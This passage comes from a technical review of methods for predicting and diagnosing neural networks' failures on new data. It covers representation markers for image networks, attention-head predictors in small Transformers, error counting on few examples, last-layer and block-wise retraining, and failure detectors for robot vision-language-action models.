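Chou and colleagues then tested the markers on networks they had not trained. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers two sets of weights for many image networks. For all 20 networks they chose, the newer weights scored higher on ImageNet, and people usually pick the higher-scoring weights. The team trained linear probes on each network with both sets of weights, using nine other image datasets that included flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

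They predicted that one set would transfer better if its D and its Ψ were each higher by more than the sum of the two estimates' standard errors. Otherwise they made no prediction. To estimate the markers, they drew 50 images from each of two random ImageNet classes and repeated this 100 times, which uses at most 10,000 labelled images.

For example, newer weights for one of the networks, a small RegNet, raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered D from 11.06 to 8.60 and Ψ from 0.933 to 0.909. Judged by either marker, the older weights were therefore the better choice, and they were more accurate than the newer ones on both cars (53.9% compared with 40.6%) and aircraft (42.8% compared with 25.9%).

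The predictions the paper lists for 14 networks were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues include a fifteenth network on the poster, which lowers the figure to 72%. Choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

Accuracy is a weak baseline here, so the improvement over it is less impressive than it looks. The markers favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 networks, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers beat that simple rule only because of one network, a Wide ResNet-50, where they favoured the newer weights and were right on eight of the nine collections.

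The markers correctly gave no clear prediction for five of the 20 networks. The 37% figure matches 67 correct comparisons out of 180, which would cover all 20 networks. If so, the newer weights won 23 of the 45 comparisons in those five networks, so neither set of weights was generally better there.

The markers did much worse on vision Transformers, which apply the design of language models to images. They were right in 12 of 27 comparisons for the three vision Transformers and in 80 of 99 for the convolutional networks. For the largest vision Transformer, they were right on only one of nine collections. The team found the markers using only convolutional networks, so the markers may not carry over to other designs.

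Chou and colleagues also tried other markers and pairs of markers on the same networks, which were right 62% to 76% of the time. They acknowledge that some did slightly better than D and Ψ. The results support the idea that heavily compressed classes transfer badly, but they don't single out a particular measure.

The savings in data are smaller than they appear. Using a frozen network on new classes already requires labelled examples of those classes to train the probe, and the same examples can be used to train a probe on each set of weights and compare them. With accuracies as far apart as 53.9% and 40.6%, 100 labelled test images would identify the better probe about 97% of the time. The markers are more useful to someone who has to choose a network before knowing what the new classes will be. The choice also matters less to someone who can retrain the whole network. When the team retrained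 on flowers and cars, the two sets of weights ended up performing similarly, though the older ones sometimes learned faster at first.

### Two rules for brackets

The bracket experiments by Li and colleagues come closer to the original problem, because their networks do have to answer on new data themselves. Each network reads a string of opening and closing brackets and accepts or rejects it. Write o(j) and c(j) for the number of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols. A string of length n satisfies the equal-count rule if

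o(n) = c(n),

and the nested rule if, in addition,

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The string "(()())" satisfies both rules. The string "())(()" has three brackets of each kind, so it satisfies the equal-count rule, but it breaks the nested rule because its first three symbols include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

Every string in the training data satisfied both rules or neither, so a network could classify them all correctly by learning either rule. To find out which rule a network had learned, the team tested it on 1,000 new strings that satisfied only the equal-count rule. The score was the percentage of these strings it rejected, so a network that follows the nested rule scores 100% and one that only counts brackets scores 0%.

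They trained 270 Transformers with one, two or three layers, varying the number of attention heads, the weight decay and the random seeds. The networks were tiny, with between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters. All of them scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 scored 0%, 28 scored at least 90%, and the rest scored in between.

Eighteen of the one-layer networks unexpectedly accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They scored about 55%, because about that share of the new strings began with a closing bracket. They could not have been using this rule on familiar strings, where it would have misclassified half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule survives from an early stage of training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of string they had seen. Many other one-layer networks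 appeared to pass through the same stage and then leave it.

### What the attention patterns predicted

To follow the nested rule, a network must detect any position j where the closing brackets so far, c(j), outnumber the opening ones, o(j). The team therefore looked for attention heads that single out these positions. At the end of a string, where the network gives its answer, each head assigns an attention weight to every earlier symbol. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold on these weights separates the symbols where c(j) > o(j) from all the others, whether the violating symbols have the higher or the lower weights. The team calls it a hierarchical head if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of symbol.

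They first used these heads in a simple test, which predicted that a network would reject most of the new strings if it had at least one hierarchical head on familiar strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. But the test identified only 68% of the networks that did, so lacking a hierarchical head is weaker evidence of failure than having one is of success.

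For a fairer test, the team fitted predictors on 150 networks and tested them on the other 120, repeating this with 50 random splits. They scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen network from the nested group above one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. They also tested a broader predictor that combined 15 summary figures about attention, and one that used only the training settings (depth, width and weight decay).

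| Predictor | Random split | Training settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 15 attention figures | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In the random splits, the training settings predicted failure better than anything measured inside the network. For example, one-layer networks never learned the nested rule, while two-layer networks usually came close. The CIFAR-10 experiments did not include this comparison, and the result suggests that training settings might rival the markers there too.

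The attention patterns became the better predictor when the team held out all the networks that shared a particular depth and weight decay. The training settings then did barely better than guessing, because they provide little information about an untried combination, while the attention patterns kept some of their predictive value. This is the stronger case for examining hidden layers, since an auditor would usually have to judge a model trained in a new way. The auditor would then have to accept a score nearer to 0.73 than to 0.85.

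The first version of the paper, which Li and colleagues released in July 2025, covered only brackets. They later added a test on English sentences with 79 larger Transformers that differed only in random seed. Each network turns a statement into a question, so "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was always the main one, so moving the first auxiliary and moving the main auxiliary gave the same answer. The two rules give different answers for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance".

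Here the predictive pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Li and colleagues found such a head in 59 of the 79 networks. Of these 59, 76% mostly moved the main auxiliary on new sentences, and this group made up 85% of all the networks that did so.

Those percentages are less impressive than they sound, because they imply that about 53 of the 79 networks (67%) generalised correctly overall. An auditor who rejected every network without the head would discard about 12 failing networks and eight that generalised correctly, and would accept about 14 failing ones. The attention pattern still adds information, because the training settings were identical and so could not have been used to predict which networks would fail.

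### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

Hierarchical heads may predict the nested rule because the networks use them to apply it. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation, which disables part of a network to see what changes. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols, erasing any pattern it had.

The effect of the ablation depended on the type of head. Some heads always put more attention on violations. In networks with these heads, the ablation lowered accuracy on the new strings, as expected if the heads help apply the nested rule. Other heads, which the team calls sign-matching, attend to violations only if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and otherwise attend to everything else. In networks with these heads, the ablation raised accuracy on the new strings. Sign-matching heads therefore indicated that a network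 followed the nested rule, even though they made it follow the rule less well. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

For this comparison, however, the team classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, while the predictor uses their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on the new ones. When the team classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the ablation tended to lower accuracy for both types. So the heads the predictor relies on did not, on the whole, work against the rule. The heads that did work against it were also good predictors, but finding them requires the new strings.

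Disabling the heads that predicted generalisation had a milder effect in the sentence task. Accuracy on new sentences changed by less than one percentage point, and every network still got all the familiar sentences right. The heads seem to be either a by-product of learning the correct rule or one of several parts that can do the same job.

The ablations also show that causal evidence from familiar data can mislead. In the bracket networks, erasing all the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, which alone would suggest that the patterns hardly mattered, but it had large effects on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24).

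### What a predictor is worth without a causal account

A marker that merely correlates with failure is enough for choosing between finished models, but not for repairing one. An engineer who mistook sign-matching heads for the cause of good generalisation and strengthened them would probably make the network worse. Similarly, training a network to have a high effective dimension might only make it resemble an untrained one. Chou and colleagues suggest training for better geometry but have not tried it.

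If we don't know why a predictor works, we also can't tell when it will stop working. The markers did badly on vision Transformers, which we could not have predicted from the correlations on convolutional networks. If we knew why compressed classes transfer badly, we might have been able to tell in advance whether the same reason applied to vision Transformers.

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for explanations of this kind. A claim about a model's internals should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that the same method gives the same result in repeated runs and on slightly different inputs. It should also be predictive, meaning that we can use it to predict what the model will do in conditions nobody has tried. They rate four families of methods and conclude that none meets all three standards. They rate attention patterns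 "no" on all three, and linear probes "yes" for reproducibility and "maybe" for the other two.

The bracket experiments suggest that this verdict on attention is too harsh. The new strings could easily have refuted the prediction that networks with a hierarchical head follow the nested rule, but it was right for 96% of those networks. However, the team designed the pattern for this one task, after working out what the nested rule requires. The sentence task needed another pattern, and with a real model whose weakness is unknown, there would be no rule to start from. The 15 general attention figures are more promising in this respect, since they did just as well on brackets without using the rule.

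Lee and colleagues add that researchers using geometric measures must commit to a specific quantity, because different quantities lead to different predictions. The quantity must also distinguish between explanations, since several changes inside a network can fit the same failure. The image markers meet the first requirement because the team had settled on D and Ψ, and on the direction of the effect, after the CIFAR-10 experiments. The ImageNet results could therefore contradict the prediction, and those for the largest vision Transformer did. The markers don't meet the second requirement, because rival measures predicted about as well.

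*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the angle between the directions in which a language model encodes two concepts. The model reliably combines concepts whose directions are nearly at right angles, for instance when answering questions that take several steps or recalling facts in different languages, but it fails when the directions are close together because the concepts interfere. The angle therefore predicts which inputs will cause trouble before anyone tests the model on those combinations, so an auditor with few test examples would know where to use them. It also gives a reason for the failure, which the image markers do not.

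Some evidence suggests that causal knowledge makes predictions more reliable. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a language model's answers would be correct in tasks such as retrieving facts and following instructions. The most reliable features had a distinctive causal role in the model's behaviour. This is consistent with the bracket experiments, which show only that a predictor can work without such a role. If both kinds of feature are available, the causal one seems the safer choice.

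Even a detailed account of a network built from familiar data can be inaccurate on new data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* describes tests of simplified copies of networks, which researchers make because they are easier to understand. The copies generally matched the originals less well on out-of-distribution data. Sometimes a copy failed where the original succeeded, and sometimes it generalised better than the original, which would hide the original's failure.

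For large language models, the benefit of examining hidden layers is still in doubt. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) asked AI agents to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's hidden layers did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The task was to explain odd behaviour that had already occurred, which differs from ranking models by how they would handle a new domain. The result is still a reason to compare any internal predictor with what can be learned from outside the model, as the bracket experiments did with training settings.

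### The models needed to establish a predictor

All these predictors appear to need little data if one counts only what is needed to judge one more model. The table also shows what it took to establish them.

| Predictor | Models behind it | Familiar data per model judged | New data used to establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension and utility | up to 672 image networks | 500 labelled images | CIFAR-100, and ImageNet photographs for some networks |
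| Hierarchical heads, brackets | 270 small Transformers | 1,000 strings | 1,000 strings |
| Main-auxiliary heads, sentences | 79 Transformers | a set of familiar sentences | sentences on which the two rules disagree |

Each image network took one to three hours to train on a powerful graphics processor, so the full grid would need about 700 to 2,000 hours, whereas the bracket networks took about 25 hours altogether. Almost no one could train even 79 copies of a large language model. Li and colleagues also warn that single attention heads may matter less in larger models.

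Fewer models would probably be enough. With 48 networks, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75–0.91. With ten networks, the interval widens to 0.47–0.96, which is still enough to show that the marker works in one setting. Most of the 672 networks were used to show that it works across designs and training algorithms, but they did not include vision Transformers. The ten networks would also have to differ in how well they handle the new data, and the only way to ensure this is to test them on it.

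## What a few labelled examples from the new domain can show

An auditor who can get even ten labelled examples from the new domain can run every model on them and count the errors instead of using predictors. A method that uses the network's internals should either detect failures more accurately than this count on the same examples or provide information the count can't, such as where in the network the fault lies.

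### Counting errors on ten examples

Suppose two models have true accuracies p and q in the new domain, where q is the higher, and an auditor tests both on n examples. If their errors are independent, the better model leads by n(q − p) correct answers on average, with a variance of n[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]. If the lead roughly follows a bell curve, then

P(better model leads) ≈ Φ( [n(q − p) − ½] / √(n[p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]) ),

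where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z. The ½ allows for the fact that leads are whole numbers.

With ten examples and accuracies of 60% and 70%, the better model gets one more example right on average, and the variance of this lead is 10 · (0.24 + 0.21) = 4.5. The better model therefore leads with probability Φ(0.5/2.12), or about 0.59. The table gives the probability for this pair of accuracies and two others.

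| True accuracies | Better model leads | Tie | Worse model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 70% | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| 60% and 80% | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| 50% and 90% | 97% | 2% | 1% |

Ten examples are enough to tell a model that fails badly from one that works, but not to choose between two mediocre ones. Correctly ranking two models with 60% and 70% accuracy 95% of the time would take about 130 examples.

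Real models often fail on the same inputs, which makes comparing their scores on ten examples more reliable. In the extreme case, the 70% model gets right everything the 60% model does, plus another tenth of all inputs. The worse model then can't lead, and the two tie only if none of the ten examples comes from that extra tenth. The probability of a tie is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the better model leads the other 65% of the time.

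### Word attributions against the count

In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) tested whether attributions could work better than this count. An attribution scores how much one input word contributed to the model's answer. If a model relies on word overlap, for example, the overlapping words should have high attributions. The team turned such expectations into simple formulas, called factors, and ranked models by a factor's average over ten examples.

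The models were fine-tuned copies of one network, most of them tuned with small amounts of data from the new domain, so that they would vary in quality. Every pair of models was ranked on each of 400 to 500 random samples of ten examples. A ranking was correct if it matched the models' order on the full test set.

One of their tests, MSGS, is artificial. In its training sentences, a grammatical feature such as an irregular past-tense verb always appears together with the word "the", so a model can rely on either. In the test sentences the two come apart, and only the grammatical feature gives the right answer. If the verb is word m and aᵢ is the attribution of word i, the factor is

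f = −(aₘ₋₂ + aₘ₋₁ + aₘ + aₘ₊₁ + aₘ₊₂).

A high f means that the verb and its neighbours contributed little to the answer, which suggests that the model relied on "the".

The team also used two parts of HANS, the test for word-overlap shortcuts, and PAWS, which contains pairs of questions in which words such as "good" and "bad" swap places. The swap can change the meaning, but a model that relies on word overlap will treat the questions as equivalent. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly. The attributions come from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, or from SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for an answer among the words.

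| Test | Counting correct answers | Best factor | Attribution method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSGS, irregular verbs | 90.9% | 92.8% | LIME |
| MSGS, "-ing" verbs | 94.5% | 94.9% | LIME |
| MSGS, adjectives | 89.9% | 93.5% | LIME |
| PAWS | 88.7% | 91.4% | SHAP |
| HANS, subsequence | 90.6% | 91.3% | SHAP |
| HANS, constituent | 81.6% | 87.1% | SHAP |

The factors won every comparison, but mostly by small margins, and the comparisons favoured them. Each winning factor targets the words that the test's designers had manipulated. On PAWS and HANS, general factors not aimed at the shortcut ranked only 50% to 75% of pairs correctly. When LIME replaced SHAP as the attribution method, the best factor's score on PAWS rose to 98.2%, but no factor beat the count on either part of HANS. An auditor would have to choose the factor and the attribution method without seeing these results.

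Singhal and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a few examples is a surprisingly strong baseline, especially for someone who knows little about how the new domain differs. Their results also agree well with the formula above. For the four PAWS networks, whose true accuracies were about 35%, 69%, 83% and 91%, the formula predicts that the count will rank 88% of pairs correctly if ties are broken at random. They measured 88.7%.

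That average includes both easy and hard pairs. For two MSGS models with accuracies of 95% and 98%, the count was right only 58% of the time, while the factor was right every time. Attributions may therefore help most in choosing between two models that both work, which is of little use for finding failures.

The factors were less reliable when the models had different designs. On PAWS, some factors ranked a particular pair correctly for every sample of ten, while others ranked it wrongly every time. The factors reflected a real difference between the designs, but that difference didn't reliably indicate which model was better. The models' own confidence was an even worse guide. Among the fine-tuned copies, ranking by confidence was right only 9.2% of the time on PAWS, so the worse model was usually more confident.

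Attributions describe the input words, not the hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether representations of the same ten examples would do better. It does suggest that the count will be hard to improve on.

### Retraining only the last layer

Researchers can use a small labelled set to retrain part of a network and see whether the failure goes away. This can help explain why the model fails, which an error count alone can't do. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained the final linear classifier, which turns the last hidden layer's representation into an answer.

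They first trained a network in the usual way on data with a spurious feature, then froze its hidden layers and discarded the final classifier. They trained a new classifier on a balanced set, with equal numbers of examples from each group. For Waterbirds, this means as many waterbirds on land as on water, and the same for landbirds. With hᵢ as the representation of image i and yᵢ as +1 or −1 for its class, they chose the weights w and the constant b to minimise

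Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ · Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first sum penalises wrong and low-confidence answers. The second pushes many weights to exactly zero, which helps because there are only about 500 images to fit 2,048 weights. Without the second sum, accuracy on the worst group was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

The original network had scored 74.9% on that group, so replacing one layer removed most of the failure. In recognising blond hair in CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The gains on text were smaller. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 74.7% in MNLI, where words like "not" often occur with the label "contradiction", and from 55.6% to 70.1% in detecting toxic comments.

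These results imply that the last hidden layer already held most of the information needed to recognise the birds, and that the fault lay largely in how the classifier weighted that information. Another experiment supports this: Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds without any mismatched birds, and it scored only 38.4% on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, almost as well as one trained only on birds against grey (95.5%).

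They also found that the network processes birds and backgrounds almost separately, so that

score(image) ≈ score(bird alone) + score.

Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", a duck contributes +2 and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as "landbird" even though it has detected the duck. A new final classifier can shrink the forest's contribution and keep the duck's.

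The retraining works best with images the network was not trained on. On CelebA, the new classifier's worst-group accuracy was only 80.7% when the team reused training images. It was 89.0% when they kept the rarest group, blond men, out of the original training and used it only to retrain the classifier. This fits Jain and colleagues' suggestion that networks memorise the few training examples from a rare group.

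Finding the individual units that cause the failure is much harder. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried this with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. A linear classifier on its last hidden layer, trained on the unbalanced Waterbirds images, scored 60.2% on the worst group. They used outlines of the birds to rank the units by how much they responded to the background. Keeping only the 100 units most focused on the bird raised the score to just 67.7%.

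Training new combinations of the units to separate information about the bird from information about the background worked better. It raised the score to 81.7%, close to the 82.9% from training on balanced images. The two kinds of information can therefore be separated, even though most units carry some of both.

### When the last layer is not enough

Retraining the last layer works only if the hidden layers have learned the right features. The Waterbirds network had already learned useful features from ImageNet. When Kirichenko and colleagues instead trained a network from scratch on the 4,795 Waterbirds images, retraining its last layer gave only 53.9% accuracy on the worst group, barely better than guessing. The same procedure without ImageNet reached 85.0% on CelebA, a much larger dataset.

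A very simple spurious feature can also prevent a network from learning the harder feature it needs. In one test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half. The network had to recognise the vehicle, but in training the digit always matched it. Retraining the last layer of this network gave about the same accuracy as retraining the last layer of a network that had never seen a vehicle, which reached about 61%. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of the training images instead of all of them, the network encoded nearly all the information about the vehicle.

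Even a large gain on the worst group does not prove that the spurious feature has lost its influence. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) retrained the last layer of a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign photographs in their data show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. To make a balanced set, they pasted patches onto some malignant images.

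| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues mapped which parts of each image activated individual units. Some units the new classifier relied on responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one. The researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

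The accuracies give a further reason for doubt. Before retraining, the network did equally badly on malignant images with and without a patch, so the pasted patches did not cause those errors. The original training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, whereas the retraining set had equal numbers. Much of the change may simply be that the network answers "malignant" more often, which would also explain why its accuracy on benign images without a patch fell by almost 17 points. After retraining, the network recognised both classes more accurately with a patch than without, so it may even have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones.

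### Retraining one block at a time

If the fault is not in the last layer, retraining other parts of the network may help to find it. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, divided networks into blocks of neighbouring layers and retrained one block at a time on a small labelled set from the new domain. The best block depended on what had changed:

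- for blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, the first block;
- for new kinds of a familiar class, such as different vegetables, a middle block;
- for spurious features, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, the last layer.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 52.6% without retraining, 79.9% after retraining the whole network and 82.8% after retraining only the best block. Retraining every layer can work less well because the network overfits the small dataset and loses some of what it learned earlier.

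A network with two layers shows why the location matters. Let

f(x) = v · φ(Bx),

where B holds the weights of the first layer, v holds those of the last, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a new camera distorts every input x into Ax, where A is a reversible transformation. Changing B to BA⁻¹ undoes the distortion, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Retraining v may not help, because the original first layer may have thrown away information that the distorted inputs carry in a different form.

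Suppose instead that the inputs stay the same but all the correct answers are multiplied by −1. Changing v to −v solves the problem. Changing B may not, because φ never produces a negative number. If every weight in v is positive, the output can't be negative whatever B is.

The team then tested whether this method could locate a fault whose position they knew. They added noise to the weights in one part of a CIFAR-10 network, then tried to repair the network by retraining each part in turn. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

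| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole network | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

When any of the three blocks was damaged, retraining that block worked far better than retraining any other single part. But when the last layer was damaged, retraining block 3 worked just as well as retraining the last layer. So a successful repair shows where a fault can be corrected, which isn't always where it arose.

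Trying every block takes one training run per block. The ratio ‖g‖/‖θ‖ takes less computation and can guide the choice of block. Here θ holds a layer's weights, and g is the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the change that training would make to them. A high ratio means that training on the new data would change the weights a lot relative to their size. In the noise experiment, this ratio was higher in the damaged part than elsewhere.

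Retraining the first block helped on corrupted images even with one labelled image per class, ten in total. However, Lee, Chen and colleagues used more labelled images from the new domain, beyond these ten, to choose the training settings and decide when to stop training.

### Classifiers on earlier layers

Retraining a block changes how the network processes its inputs. One can instead freeze the network and test which layer contains the most useful information. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, trained a linear probe on each layer of a frozen network to do the network's original task. They then compared the probes on earlier layers with the probe on the last hidden layer. Training that last probe amounts to retraining the final classifier.

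One version of the experiment used labelled images from the new domain to train the probes. The earlier layers helped most when these images were scarce. With at most 3% of the available images, the best earlier layer beat the last one by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA and 27.0 on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with several spurious features. On Waterbirds, 3% is about 15 images. With all of the roughly 500 Waterbirds images, the advantage nearly disappeared, as the layer before the last scored 94.0% and the last layer scored 93.9%.

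In the other version, they trained the probes only on the network's original training data. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Original network | New probe on last hidden layer | Probe on best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 56.0% | 82.0% |
| MultiCelebA | not stated | 20.8% | 46.0% |

So most of the repair on CelebA came from using a different layer and needed no new training examples. The gains were smaller for other kinds of shift, at 2 to 5 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and less than 1 point on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet's classes in unfamiliar styles. Vision Transformers also gained less than convolutional networks.

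Both versions need extra labelled images to choose the layer. When Uselis and Oh trained probes on 3% of the new images, they used the other 97% to choose the layer and the training settings. The Waterbirds result therefore took about 500 labelled images, although only 15 were used to train the probes. When they trained only on the original data, they still used a separate set to choose the layer. For Waterbirds, that set has 1,199 labelled images, half of them with mismatched backgrounds.

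An auditor could avoid choosing a layer for each dataset by always using the one just before the last hidden layer. In the convolutional networks, this layer beat the last hidden layer on every dataset where the team compared all the layers. On Waterbirds, it scored 86.7% without any training on new data, nearly as high as the best layer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, with probes trained on new data, it gained only 0.5 points over the last hidden layer, while the layer one step earlier gained 5.4. The best layer for a given type of corruption also often differed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

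Earlier layers usually have more units, which might explain their advantage. To check, Uselis and Oh reduced every layer of a CIFAR-10 network to its 512 strongest directions. The best earlier layer still scored 74.6% on corrupted images, compared with 69.9% for the last layer.

They suggest that the last hidden layer is more sensitive to the change of data. For each group of inputs, such as blond men, they calculated

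sensitivity = |1 − D(train, test) / D(train, train)|,

where D is the average squared distance between representations at a given layer. If the average squared distance is 10 between two training images of blond men and 12 between a training image and a test image, the sensitivity is 0.2. For rare groups in CelebA and MultiCelebA, it was much higher at the last hidden layer than at earlier ones. The network had apparently moved the few blond men it trained on to places where new blond men don't land, which again suggests memorisation.

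This helps reconcile the result with the success of last-layer retraining. The last hidden layer contains the information needed to recognise the bird or the hair colour, and 500 balanced examples are enough to extract it. With fewer examples, or only the original training data, a probe on that layer is more likely to learn a pattern that doesn't hold for new inputs. Similarly, a probe on a fairly late layer can do well on corrupted images even though the first block is the best one to retrain, because probe accuracy measures how much usable information remains at a layer, not how much retraining that layer would help.

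These methods need more data than it takes to detect the failure. Suppose somebody suspects that a network relies on the background, and collects ten photographs of waterbirds on land. A network with 75% accuracy on such images will make at least two errors about 76% of the time, compared with about 3% for a network with 97% accuracy. The other 490 or so images that these methods need are used to locate and repair the fault. The images must also be balanced across the spurious feature, so somebody must already know what that feature is.

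## Predicting failures of robot and vision-language models from their hidden layers

Even a few hundred labelled examples can be hard to collect for models that control robots, because each example is a whole attempt at a task, which somebody has to set up, run and judge. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and produces the robot's movements. These models are also prone to generalisation failures. According to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), they succeed in 80% to 90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% at new ones.

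Several teams have trained probes that read a robot model's hidden layers while it attempts a task and raise an alarm if it seems likely to fail. Most of these probes need failed attempts to learn from. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that collecting many varied failures can be costly and unsafe, and that the collected failures may not include those that occur in new conditions.

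*VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that needs no examples of failed attempts. It measures how far the last layer's representations are from those of the fine-tuning data, and checks whether the robot's successive plans agree. But unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to failure. In *VLA-Scope*, Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026) changed the lighting, the camera angle or some other condition in 1,400 simulated attempts, and the robot still succeeded in 751 of them.

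### One label for a whole attempt

SAFE is the method that most later work builds on. It trains a small network on the robot model's last hidden layer, using both successful and failed attempts. In one version, the failure score at step t is

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)),

where eₜ is the representation at step t, g is the small network and σ is the sigmoid. Each step adds between 0 and 1 to the score. Training minimises

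Σ (t − sₜ) over all steps of failed attempts + Σ sₜ over all steps of successful attempts.

The first sum pushes the score at every step of a failed attempt towards 1, and the second pushes the score at every step of a successful attempt towards 0. If a robot picks up a pot correctly but drops it halfway through, SAFE treats the attempt as a failure from the first step. The advantage is that each attempt needs only one label.

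Gu and colleagues tested SAFE in simulation and on a real robot arm, where they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random failed attempt above a random successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On unseen simulated tasks, SAFE averaged 78%, compared with 74% for the best existing method. On the real robot, it scored 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on unseen ones.

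Attempt length was also a spurious feature, because the simulator stopped an attempt as soon as the robot succeeded. Failed attempts therefore always lasted longer, and a detector that only counted steps would have looked perfect. To prevent this, the team compared all attempts at a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

### Detailed labels for a few attempts

SAFE's labels are wrong for the part of a failed attempt before anything goes wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this without collecting more labels. Its training requires only that the highest score in a failed attempt exceed the highest score in a successful one by some margin, and that scores rise once the failure seems to begin. When they instead labelled every step of a failed attempt as a failure, the average of their accuracies on failed and successful attempts fell by about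 19 percentage points.

Another solution is to have people mark when each failure begins, but only for the most informative attempts. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, first train a detector on rough labels that a program computes from the robot's planned movements. These labels are higher when successive plans disagree and when movements are large. The detector then gives each step a failure probability p, whose uncertainty is

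H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. The team averages it over each attempt and has people label every step of the most uncertain attempts, up to 15% of the total. They then train the detector further on these labels.

They used LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks with 50 attempts at each. They trained on 90 attempts, 60% of those at three of the tasks, and kept the other seven tasks for testing. The paper describes the 15% in two ways, which would mean about 14 or about 22 attempts with detailed labels. π₀, one of the three robot models they tested, fails in only 18.6% of its attempts, so the 90 would contain about 17 failures.

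For π₀, FailureSpot's AUROC for individual steps on unseen tasks was 90.5%, compared with 76.6% for SAFE. Labelling the same number of attempts at random gave 78.3%, so the choice of which attempts to label mattered. FailureSpot's advantage was smaller for a second model (85.8% against 81.9%), and for a third, OpenVLA, SAFE scored slightly higher (67.7% against 66.5%).

Ma and colleagues also found that adding attempts with rough labels improved the detector, but adding detailed labels improved it far more. With rough labels alone, the score for π₀ was 30.7%, well below guessing, probably because π₀ often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp. Its plans then agree with each other, so the program gives those steps a low failure score. Rough labels can save work, but a detector trained without any human labels may learn the opposite of what it should.

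### Training on the steps before a failure

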